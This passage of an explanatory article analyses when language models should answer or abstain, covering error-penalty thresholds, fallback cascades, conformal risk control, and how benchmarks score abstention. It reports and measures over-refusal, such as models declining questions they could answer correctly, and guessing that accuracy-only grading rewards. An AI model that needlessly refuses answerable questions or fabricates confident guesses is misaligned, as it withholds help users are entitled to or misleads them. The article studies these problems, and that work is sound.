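|---|---|---|
| phones the town archivist | 0.8 | 0.95 |
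| leaves the year out | 0 | 0.75 |
| has held up the page for nothing | −0.3 | 0.675 |

A guess that is 85% likely to be right scores 0.4 on average. The model should answer the second and third journalists but not the first, because the archivist is worth twice as much as the guess.

The error penalty, λ, can also vary between users. Suppose a guess is 70% likely to be right and a refusal is worth 0 to everyone. For a user writing a pub quiz, with λ = 1, the answer is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. For a user engraving a plaque, with λ = 9, it is worth 0.7 − 9 × 0.3 = −2.0 points. A model that treats both users the same way therefore either answers and loses 2 points for the engraver, or refuses and forgoes 0.4 points for the quiz writer.

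If the model can't tell these users apart, the better policy depends on how common each kind is. If a share s of users are engravers, answering everyone scores 0.4(1 − s) − 2s = 0.4 − 2.4s on average, which is positive only if fewer than one user in six is an engraver. Averaging their scores also means assuming that a correct answer is worth the same to both kinds of user, which the threshold formula doesn't require.

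### What a fallback is worth

When a fallback takes over after a refusal, the abstention value depends on the probability q that the fallback answers correctly and on its price k, in points:

γ = q − λ(1 − q) − k.

Substituting this into the threshold formula gives

t = q − k / (1 + λ).

If an archivist charges nothing and is right 95% of the time, then γ = 0.8 and t = 0.95, as for the first journalist. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same threshold for a small model that can hand its task to a larger one. The threshold is the larger model's reliability minus the ratio of its price to the cost of an error.

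When the user must have an answer, a higher error penalty makes the burden of using the fallback matter less, but it never raises the threshold above q, the probability that the fallback is right. If the archivist is right only 60% of the time and the engraver has to carve a year, a model that is 70% sure should answer even at λ = 9. If the engraver can leave the year off, the threshold goes back to 0.9, because a blank scores 0 and the archivist's guess scores −3 on average.

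Shaikh assumes that the fallback is equally reliable on every question it receives. In practice, models tend to fail on the same questions. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, used this overlap to save money in cascades, where a small model passes difficult questions to a larger one. They let the small model decline a question when the larger one would probably fail too. Averaged over six benchmarks, this raised abstentions by 4.1% and reduced costs by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%.

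Theory can allow for different fallbacks. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) treats classical abstention as a special case of deferral, with a single expert and a constant cost, and notes that an expert's cost can also depend on the question.

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, suggest stating such costs in dollars. They define the price of an error or an abstention as the most a user would pay to avoid it. For medical diagnosis, they take a typical malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a payout. That comes to $333 per error, although they also describe the price as about $1,000. If a doctor who is always right charges $50 to review a case, Chow's rule sets the threshold at 0.85 for an error price of $333 and at 0.95 for $1,000.

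The "user" in this calculation is the organisation that runs the model. An error that harms a patient but never leads to a lawsuit costs the organisation nothing, so a threshold based on its costs could be far too low to protect the patient.

### Cascades that make use of "I don't know"

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, built a fallback from other versions of the same model. They trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with penalties of 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 for wrong answers, and the versions with higher penalties abstained more. They tested these on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and the rest always lie. Each puzzle went first to the version trained with the highest penalty. If that version replied "I don't know", the puzzle passed to the one with the next highest penalty, and so on. The first answer was final.

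This cascade solved 88.1% of the puzzles with an average of 2.2 queries, compared with 84% for the least cautious version alone. It left fewer than 1% unanswered and got 11.5% wrong.

In a second experiment, one version, trained with a penalty of 1, retried a puzzle whenever it abstained. Because a model's outputs are partly random, a new attempt can follow a different line of reasoning. Allowing up to 64 attempts raised the share of puzzles solved from 77.5% to 92.5% and cut abstentions from 19.5% to 0.5%. Wrong or unusable replies rose from 3% to 7%. Out of every 100 puzzles, about 19 abstentions became 15 right answers and 4 wrong or unusable ones.

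These figures give a rough value for an abstention when the system asks again. For a user with λ = 1, an abstention is worth (15 − 4) / 19.5 ≈ 0.56 points instead of 0, which raises the answer threshold from 0.5 to 0.78. For a user with λ = 9, it is worth (15 − 36) / 19.5 ≈ −1.1 points, so this user would be better off if the system accepted the first refusal. The two cases differ only in the penalty λ.

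Mohamadi and colleagues also ran the five-step cascade with a larger model on MATH, a set of competition problems. It solved 90.0% of them with 1.58 queries on average. The table compares this cascade with a version that stops before the least cautious model.

| Cascade on MATH | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four versions | 88.54% | 6.86% | 4.60% |
| All five versions | 89.97% | 9.96% | 0.07% |

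The last version adds 1.43 points of right answers and 3.10 points of wrong ones, so it is worth using only if λ is below about 0.46. It gets about 89% of all the problems right, but only 31% of those that the other four declined. A fallback's average accuracy can therefore be a very poor guide to q, because a fallback is used only on questions that were too hard for something else.

A cautious model can also send its fallback many questions that it could have answered itself. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested eleven models on multiple-choice questions that invite common misconceptions, using a method that makes a model assess its confidence before answering. At a confidence threshold of 0.90, the models declined 12.4% of all questions and answered 8.9% wrongly, compared with 13.1% when they reasoned step by step and had to answer. The models would therefore have got roughly two thirds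 of the declined questions right. Without a fallback, this much caution is worthwhile only if λ is above about 2.

When errors are expensive, it can be better to skip the cautious small model. On difficult mathematics problems, Zellinger and Thomson found that a large model alone typically beat a cascade once an error cost as little as $0.10. The exception was a cascade that started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model alone at error costs up to $10,000. Llama performed comparatively poorly on its own, but it was good at flagging its doubtful answers.

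### A target error rate set by the operator

Most systems leave the threshold to whoever builds or runs them. In the framework of Wen and colleagues, the designer chooses the function that turns confidence into a full or partial refusal. An operator who can't put a price on errors can choose a target error rate, α, and use *conformal risk control* to find a threshold that meets it:

1. Collect questions with known answers, called the calibration set, and record the model's answer and a confidence score for each.
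2. For each candidate threshold, find the error rate among the answers that score above it, and add a margin for the chance that the sample was lucky.
3. Use the lowest threshold at which the error rate plus the margin is still at most α.

The usual guarantee is that the error rate among answered questions will be at most α with a chosen probability, such as 90%. New questions must resemble the calibration set, but the guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. Poor scores do lead to more abstentions.

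Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the least a system must abstain to meet a target. Let μ be the error rate when the model answers everything. In the best case, every declined question is one the model would have got wrong. If it declines a share a of the questions, errors fall to μ − a, and they must not exceed α(1 − a). Therefore

a ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

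On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the models Kotte tested were wrong 80.4% of the time on average. To keep errors to 10% of the questions they answered, they would have to decline at least 78.2% of all the questions, however good their confidence scores were.

Real systems decline more than this minimum. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, set a target error rate of 15% for two small open models. On questions about a passage, the models answered 46.2% of the questions, and the error rate was 14.3%. On medical multiple-choice questions, they answered 58.7%, and the error rate was 13.8%. The method's guarantee is weaker than the usual one because it holds only in the limit as the calibration set grows.

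Requiring new questions to resemble the old ones is a serious restriction. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and used it on another where the model's error rate exceeded the target, the system missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard risk control exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials even when the questions were familiar and only the proportions of different groups shifted. With separate thresholds by subject and difficulty, two models stayed within the budget in all 500 trials on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

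Even when a guaranteed error rate holds, it does not protect every user equally. A system can have a 10% error rate when two thirds of its answers are certain to be right and the rest are only 70% likely to be. The engraver needs an answer that is at least 90% likely to be right, but might receive one of the less reliable ones. An operator could set a stricter target for engravers than for quiz writers, but would need to tell them apart and have enough test questions for each group. Salem and colleagues required at least 30 per group.

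### A threshold learned from feedback

Calibration needs known answers, which a deployed chatbot seldom has, though it may have user ratings. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a system that adjusts its threshold for abstaining after each thumbs up or down.

The system starts with 1,000 candidate thresholds, all equally probable. For each question, it draws one at random and answers if the model's confidence score meets that threshold. It then makes thresholds that lead to errors or unnecessary refusals less probable. One rating provides information about many thresholds. If the model answers with a score of 0.8 and the user gives a thumbs down, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same bad answer, so the system makes them all less probable.

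The operator still chooses the target error rate. Lee and colleagues proved that any excess over the target shrinks towards zero at about 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, provided the system doesn't end up declining almost everything. This holds even if someone picks questions to defeat the system. In a simulated conversation with a 10% target, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an error rate of about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with 19% when it answered everything.

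As with conformal methods, the guarantee covers the average over all questions. When Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions and set a target error rate of 10%, the actual rate was 5–7% on the easier set and 16–21% on the harder one. People who mostly ask hard questions would get errors about three times as often as those who ask easy ones.

Language models rated the answers in these experiments, and in the main tests the rater could see the correct answer. Real users often can't tell that an answer is false, and the people Nahar and colleagues surveyed were fairly satisfied with false ones. A thumbs down also doesn't reflect the stakes, since it counts the same from the quiz writer as from the engraver. Learning a separate threshold for each person would avoid the averaging, but few people ask one chatbot 15,000 questions and rate every reply.

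### Stating confidence and leaving the choice to the user

A model can avoid choosing a threshold if it gives its best guess with a probability. If it answers "1931, about 70% likely", the quiz writer can use the year and score 0.4 points on average, while the engraver can ignore it and score 0. Each gets the best result available, and the model needs no information about either user.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for this approach because abstaining discards so many correct answers. They simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and whose stated probabilities are accurate on average. To cut errors to 5%, it had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Over 100 questions, that means losing 39 correct answers to avoid about 20 wrong ones, which is a bad trade at λ = 1 but a very good one at λ = 9. Attaching an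 expression of doubt could keep those answers available to users who want them.

Yona and colleagues ask for expressions of doubt that match the model's own uncertainty, meaning its tendency to give a conflicting answer if asked again. This is easier to achieve than an accurate probability of being right, but less useful to the engraver, because a model that gives the same false year every time would sound sure of it. They call such cases honest mistakes and expect that only better knowledge will remove them.

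The stated numbers are often too high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a study of how models communicate risk, cites earlier research in which models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, whatever the quality of their explanations. If a model claims 94% for an answer that is 70% likely to be right, the engraver will accept it and lose 2 points on average, as if the model had given no number. The number may also measure something other than the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models rated their answers on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", then chose whether to commit to each answer or abstain. The ratings predicted that choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right.

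An operator can correct a model's overconfidence if the model gives lower confidence ratings to answers that are less likely to be right. The operator can check how often answers rated 94% are right and show users that figure instead.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), which compares percentages, labels and phrases as confidence indicators for chatbots, notes that percentages improved people's decisions in earlier studies but can be hard to interpret and act on. How the uncertainty is displayed also matters. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw uncertainty marked on individual tokens were more confident in their final answers than people who saw it marked on the relations stated in the text, although the underlying information was much the same. A person who has read a guess also can't entirely disregard it. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people still mostly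 gave the same answer as the AI even after it expressed doubt. For a user with a great deal to lose, a refusal may still be safer than a guess with a warning.

### Asking about the stakes or inferring them

A model could instead ask the user what depends on the answer. If the user could be either the quiz writer or the engraver, the reply matters only when the model's guess is between 50% and 90% likely to be right, because the model should decline to answer both below 50% and answer both above 90%. At 70%, with equal numbers of quiz writers and engravers, a model that doesn't ask does best by always declining, which scores 0. Asking lets it answer only the quiz writers, which raises the average score to 0.2, so asking is worthwhile if the burden of the extra exchange on the user amounts to less than 0.2 points.

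A model can infer the stakes without taking any of the user's time, but mistaking an engraver for a quiz writer loses 2 points, while the opposite mistake loses only 0.4. The model should therefore answer only if it thinks there is less than a one-in-six chance that the user is an engraver. When a question gives no hint of its purpose, the model can rarely be that confident, unless high stakes are rare among people who ask it.

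Few studies test either approach directly. *PassiveQA*, for example, lets a model ask for missing facts, but not about the consequences of a mistake. *I-CALM* (2026) treats the choice to answer as depending on stakes as well as confidence, but it states the payoffs in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to infer them. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a model raises its answer threshold when only the context shows that a mistake would be serious.

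The nearest test is *ContextAdapt* (2026), which measures whether models act on values such as honesty and confidentiality in ways that suit the situation. It tested 12 models on matched high-stakes and low-stakes scenarios. The models behaved appropriately in 93.7% of the high-stakes cases and 83.4% of the low-stakes ones. But the gap exceeded 20 percentage points in 43 of the 144 combinations of model, field and value, and in 5 of those 43 the model did worse when the stakes were high. In medical scenarios about honesty, several models reliably disclosed information when omitting it would have serious consequences but often left it out when the consequences looked minor. Models clearly respond to stakes in the context, but disclosing a known fact is a different skill from declining to guess.

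Early evidence also suggests that models represent stakes internally. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) identified a direction in a model's internal state that separates high-stakes prompts from low-stakes ones. Adding it while the model answered everyday questions produced more disclaimers and words like "carefully". When asked about buying a laptop, for example, the model advised considering long-term financial goals. Subtracting the direction on high-stakes prompts made the replies more directive. These are changes in tone, and a model can sound more careful without abstaining more often.

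*Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites a 2025 finding that models are less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious. If that holds generally, users with the most to lose get less help deciding whether to rely on an answer.

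## How tests score abstention and detect over-abstention

A test has to score every reply by the same rule, no matter who might ask the question in real life. Most tests of language models count only correct answers, so abstentions and errors both score 0.

### Why accuracy grading favours guessing

When λ and γ are both 0, the answer threshold is also 0. A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues state formally that under binary grading, abstaining is never among a model's best replies, whatever it believes about the correct answers. On OpenAI's website, they give the example of a birthday the model doesn't know. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so over 3,650 such questions a model that guesses can expect about 10 points, while a model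 that says "I don't know" gets none.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten popular benchmarks use binary grading, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains an invented fact. Language models also grade some of the other tests, and they sometimes accept a wrong answer. If a grader accepts one wrong answer in ten, a guess that is 40% likely to be right has a 46% chance of earning the point.

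If two models know the same things, but one declines to answer when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser will rank higher on accuracy tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that a few extra tests for hallucination can't offset this while hundreds of accuracy tests reward guessing, so they want to change the scoring of the main tests.

### Stating the threshold in the question

The preprint proposes adding an instruction to each question that the model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. This formula gives a deduction of 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. The preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75, but this must be a slip, since a deduction of 2 gives a threshold of two thirds.

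School exams have long used penalties like this. Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Exam penalties can be much milder, though. If a question has five options and a wrong answer loses a quarter of a point, a blind guess scores 0 on average, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of only 0.2.

Earlier hallucination tests had penalised errors, but Kalai and colleagues say that most didn't state the penalty in their instructions. Without that information, a model can't work out when to answer, so its score depends partly on whether its usual tendency to abstain happens to suit the test. They also want a stated penalty in established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, where developers already compete.

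The table lists some rules now in use, with the threshold that each one implies.

| Rule | Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-Omniscience, a public leaderboard | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *I-CALM*, main experiment | 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 | −t/(1 − t) | 0 | t |
| *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* | 1 − τ | −τ | 0 | τ |

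Rules with the same threshold reward the same policy, even if they assign different points. Subtracting 0.4 from each of the I-CALM payoffs and dividing the results by 0.6 gives 1, −2.33 and 0, which are the scores under Kalai's rule at t = 0.7. I-CALM's 0.4 points for abstaining therefore give a model no more reason to abstain than Kalai's 0 does at that threshold. Likewise, AA-Omniscience's rule matches Kalai's at t = 0.5, and the last rule in the table matches Kalai's whenever τ equals t.

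### How a small penalty reverses a ranking

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show how much the scoring rule matters. Kalai and colleagues compared two of the company's models in September 2025. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%.

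o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini's. If each error loses λ points and abstaining scores zero, the scores per 100 questions are 22 − 26λ for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 24 − 75λ for o4-mini. These are equal when 49λ = 2, so gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer model, scores higher at any penalty above about 0.04.

| Error penalty λ | Threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
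|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | **24** | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | **15.5** | 5.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −51 | **0** |
| 3 | 0.75 | −56 | −201 | **0** |

With λ = 1, a program that printed "I don't know" 100 times would beat both models. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* gives an identity that explains why. If a correct answer earns 1 − τ points and a wrong one loses τ, a model's average score is its coverage multiplied by (1 − selective risk − τ). A model therefore beats always abstaining only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds τ. That share was 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini (22 of 48) and 24% for o4-mini (24 of 99).

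The table shows only how the models' actual replies score at different penalties. It doesn't show how either model would have behaved if the question had stated a penalty of 3, since a model could have declined to answer more often in response.

Instead of setting a penalty, some tests report the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a Google benchmark lists this "attempted accuracy" beside ordinary accuracy. GPT-5 declined 13% of the questions and correctly answered 55.7% of all questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. Attempted accuracy is 1 minus selective risk, so it too needs to be read alongside coverage.

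### AA-Omniscience

The best-known public leaderboard that penalizes errors is *AA-Omniscience* (2025), run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It launched with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and an abstention scores 0. The total is scaled to 100 questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100, and a model that declined every question would score 0.

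The company's reasons resemble OpenAI's, except that it argues that while models should never make up facts, attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. Kalai and colleagues, by contrast, name a coding benchmark as a good place for error penalties. Accuracy grading does less harm when someone can test a faulty program before relying on it than when the tests miss the fault or a person must spend an hour finding out that the program doesn't work.

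When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, only three models scored above 0. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, slightly more than the 0 a model would get by abstaining on every question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later led Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for the same version of the benchmark with a score of 44.

In October 2026 the company replaced the questions with a harder set of 3,000, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. At the start of November, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard had these three models at the top:

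| Model | Net score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. The page also gives Carbon's *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct, as 11%. If Carbon got a share A of the questions right, its net score was A − 0.11(1 − A) = 0.54, so it got about 59% right and about 5% wrong. Carbon led despite having fewer right answers because it declined most of what it didn't know. Fable 5.1 would lead at any penalty λ below about 0.5. At λ = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable 5.1 about 2.

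Models with the same leaderboard score can also differ in caution. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor on the original questions and found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. Right and wrong answers each increased by 1.8 per 100 questions, so both models scored 43.4. A user with λ = 0.5 should prefer Fable 5.1. A user with λ = 3 should prefer the older model, though using no model would be slightly better still.

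### A combined index with a moving threshold

Artificial Analysis treats abstention differently in its overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. The index is a weighted average of nine tests, and AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of it, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Instead of the net score, the index uses accuracy, which counts for 10 of the 15 points, and 1 minus the hallucination rate, which counts for the other 5.

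A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0 and score 5 of the 15 points. A model that answered every question, and so had a hallucination rate of 100%, would need 50% accuracy to match it. On the older leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model with little factual knowledge, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 20, has a hallucination rate of 20/40, or 50%. If it learns to answer 10 of the declined questions correctly, the rate becomes 20/30, or 67%, although it makes no new mistakes. Its net score rises from 40 to 50. In the Index, it gains 1 point for accuracy and loses 0.83 for its hallucination rate.

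As a result, the Index has no fixed answer threshold. Let A be a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions. Its contribution to the Index is 10A + 5(1 − h) points. If it answers one more question that it used to decline, this contribution rises on average only when the answer's probability of being right exceeds

1 / (1 + 2(1 − A) − h).

This threshold is about 0.58 for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 1 for Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 would therefore gain almost nothing by answering more questions, even if it got them all right, but it could gain by declining questions it now gets wrong. The net score's incentive is simpler because the threshold is 0.5 for every model.

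Other parts of the Index still use plain accuracy. HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, prompts models to state their confidence but scores only whether the answer is right. In a separate legal benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a document with any material hallucination scores 0. Submitting nothing would presumably also score 0, so denying credit for hallucinations doesn't encourage a model to abstain, even when its work is probably wrong.

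### What a low error rate can hide

When a test penalizes errors, a model can score higher by abstaining when it is unsure, but a cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered. SimpleQA's figures don't show how often this happens. For example, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions, and it might have been able to answer none of those correctly, or a third of them.

A crude measure of over-abstention counts every refusal of a question that has an answer. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used such a measure in *HalluLens*, a benchmark with questions drawn from Wikipedia, which models are very likely to have seen in training. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, falsely refused 56.77% of the questions. But a model can forget or never properly learn what it has seen, so some of those refusals will have prevented errors.

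To separate useful refusals from needless ones, a tester needs to know what the model would have said. *I-CALM*, from April 2026, finds out by asking twice. The model may answer or abstain at first, and whenever it abstains, a second prompt requires its best guess. Every question then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the model answered and whether its answer or forced answer was right. The researchers calculate three measures from them:

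- *Error capture* is the share of wrong answers, forced ones included, that the model withheld at first.
- *Correct-answer retention* is the share of right answers, forced ones included, that it gave at first.
- *Abstention informedness*, J, is the sum of the two minus 1.

J is 0 for a model that declines everything (error capture 1, retention 0) or answers everything (error capture 0, retention 1), and about 0 for one that declines at random. It reaches 1 only when the model declines exactly the questions it would get wrong, and it is negative if the model tends to decline the questions it knows.

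### What happens when a prompt permits "I don't know"

The main experiment used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure people and things. A plain prompt told models to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. The I-CALM prompt instead asked for a confidence score with each answer and stated the payoffs of 1, −1 and 0.4. It also listed five principles, including "Always tell the truth" and a rule against making assumptions without evidence.

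| Model and prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, no instruction to abstain | 97% | 53.3% | 0.050 | 0.994 | 0.044 |
| GPT-5 mini, "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.877 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.636 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, "I don't know" | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.306 |
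| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B, no instruction to abstain | 96.3% | 68.3% | 0.051 | 0.997 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3 8B, "I don't know" | 0.2% | 12.1% | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

With the plain prompt, Llama 3 8B had the lowest selective risk in the table, 12.1%, because it answered only 2 questions in every 1,000. It could have answered many more, since it got about 30% of all the questions right when the prompt didn't mention abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions with the plain prompt. A prompt that works well with one model can make another abstain on nearly every question, and selective risk alone isn't enough to detect this.

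For GPT-5 mini, the published rates imply the following results per 100 questions.

| Prompt | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Declined, best guess right | Declined, best guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction to abstain | 45 | 52 | 0 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 23 | 6 | 26 | 45 |
| I-CALM | 36 | 20 | 9 | 35 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini refused to answer 71 questions. The crude measure counts all 71 refusals as false because every question had an answer. Only 26 of the refusals withheld a right answer, though that was still more right answers than the model gave.

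Forced answers are an imperfect measure of what a model knows, because some are lucky guesses and the wording of the first prompt may affect the second reply. With forced answers included, GPT-5 mini answered about 48% of the questions correctly under the plain prompt and 45% under I-CALM, though its knowledge was the same.

A simpler method ranks all of a model's answers, including forced ones, by verbal confidence and shows only the top ones. At the same coverage as I-CALM, it had a higher J for GPT-5 mini (0.482 against 0.444), but a lower J for Gemini (0.328 against 0.380) and a much lower one for Llama (0.275 against 0.490). The paper reports that I-CALM improves J over this method by an average of 28.7%, but this is the mean of a fall of 8% and rises of 16% and 78%, so most of it comes from Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

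### When declining a known answer is right

J measures how well a model chooses what to decline, but not whether it declines too often or too rarely for a given user. GPT-5 mini did clearly better on J with I-CALM's prompt than with the plain one. The table of scores, calculated from the unrounded shares with γ = 0, shows less clearly which prompt is better.

| Prompt | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
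| No instruction to abstain | **45** | −6 | −110 |
| "I don't know" | 23 | 16 | **4** |
| I-CALM | 36 | 16 | −24 |

The two prompts that allow abstention score almost the same at λ = 1. At λ = 3, only the plain prompt scores higher than declining every question, even though it leads the model to withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right.

I-CALM does better on J because J has its own threshold for answering. Let π be the share of all questions that the model gets right, counting forced answers, and let p be the probability that a given answer is right. A right answer adds to J in proportion to 1/π, and a wrong one subtracts in proportion to 1/(1 − π). Answering therefore raises J on average when p/π > (1 − p)/(1 − π), which simplifies to p > π. The threshold is about 45% for GPT-5 mini on PopQA and about 27% for Llama 3 8B, and it would be 95% for a model that knew 95%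 of the answers. J is useful for checking whether a model refuses the right questions, but a user with a known λ is better served by comparing scores.

It also follows that declining a question isn't necessarily a mistake when the model's forced answer is right. Suppose a model declines 100 questions on which its guesses are 60% likely to be right, and λ is 3. It withholds about 60 right answers, but answering all 100 would score 60 − 120 = −60 points. A fairer test of over-abstention is whether the forced answers to declined questions are right more often than the threshold. For GPT-5 mini under the plain prompt, 36% of these answers were right. If the only choice were to answer all the declined questions or none, declining would be better at any λ above about 0.57. A more precise check would group the declined questions by the model's stated confidence in its forced answers and test each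 group separately, because a set of mostly wild guesses can include a few answers the model knows well.

### The payoff experiments

The I-CALM researchers also removed parts of their prompt to see what each one did for GPT-5 mini.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 43% | 0.33 |
| Without the confidence score | 25% | 26% | 0.30 |
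| Without the principles | 68% | 42% | 0.38 |

Removing the confidence score more than halved coverage. The model made fewer errors, but J fell, which means many of the extra refusals must have withheld right answers. The plain "I don't know" prompt, which also doesn't ask for a confidence score, has the same fault. Removing the payoffs or the principles had the opposite effect, and the model made more errors.

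In another test, the researchers made one payoff at a time extremely large. The first row below closely matches the version without the principles, so the prompts seem to have left them out. The coverage figures are derived from the other columns.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Best policy | Coverage | Selective risk | Error capture | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | Answer above 0.70 | 69% | 41.8% | 0.481 | 0.900 |
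| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | Answer above 0.01 | 75% | 44.5% | 0.400 | 0.942 |
| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | Answer above 0.99 | 69% | 42.5% | 0.474 | 0.906 |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Always abstain | 43% | 28.5% | 0.776 | 0.677 |

Raising the penalty for an error from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. GPT-5 mini then lost about 29 points per question under the announced payoffs, while declining every question would have scored 0.4 per question. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 cut coverage to 43%, although abstaining on every question would have maximized the score. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number changed little, which is consistent with the threshold formula but would also happen if the payoffs had no effect on the model's behavior.

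The prompt influences how often GPT-5 mini abstains, but the announced numbers don't set its threshold as the formula requires. An operator who wants a particular threshold would have to test several payoffs and choose the one that works best.

The researchers compared three versions of the prompt in 15 combinations of model and dataset: one with no reward for abstaining, one with a reward, and the full prompt with principles. Error capture rose at each step in all 15 combinations, and J rose at each step in 14. For Gemini and Llama on PopQA, the largest gain in J came from adding the principles, which contain no numbers.

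### Whether any threshold is arbitrary

A tester who sets t = 0.75 makes one error cancel out three correct answers, but nothing about the questions makes 3 the right number. Kalai and colleagues accept this, saying that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely real-world harm but is impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They argue that a stated threshold makes grading fair even if the tester picked it at random, because every model is given the scoring rule. They add that one model could then be the best at every threshold. If the threshold is unstated, no single policy can be best at every threshold unless the model is always right.

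This answers the complaint about fairness better than the complaint about usefulness. A score at t = 0.75 is fair to the models, but the pub quiz writer and the plaque engraver can't tell from it which model to use. Leaving tests as they are would be no less arbitrary, because accuracy grading sets t at 0, which suits only users for whom errors are harmless.

Testers can avoid the choice by reporting results for a range of thresholds. The easiest way is to publish the shares of right, wrong and declined answers, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA, so that anyone can calculate a score for their own λ. If a model's behaviour is fixed, its scores form a straight line when plotted against λ. Two models' lines can cross, as those of Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 do near λ = 0.5, and which model scores higher then depends on λ.

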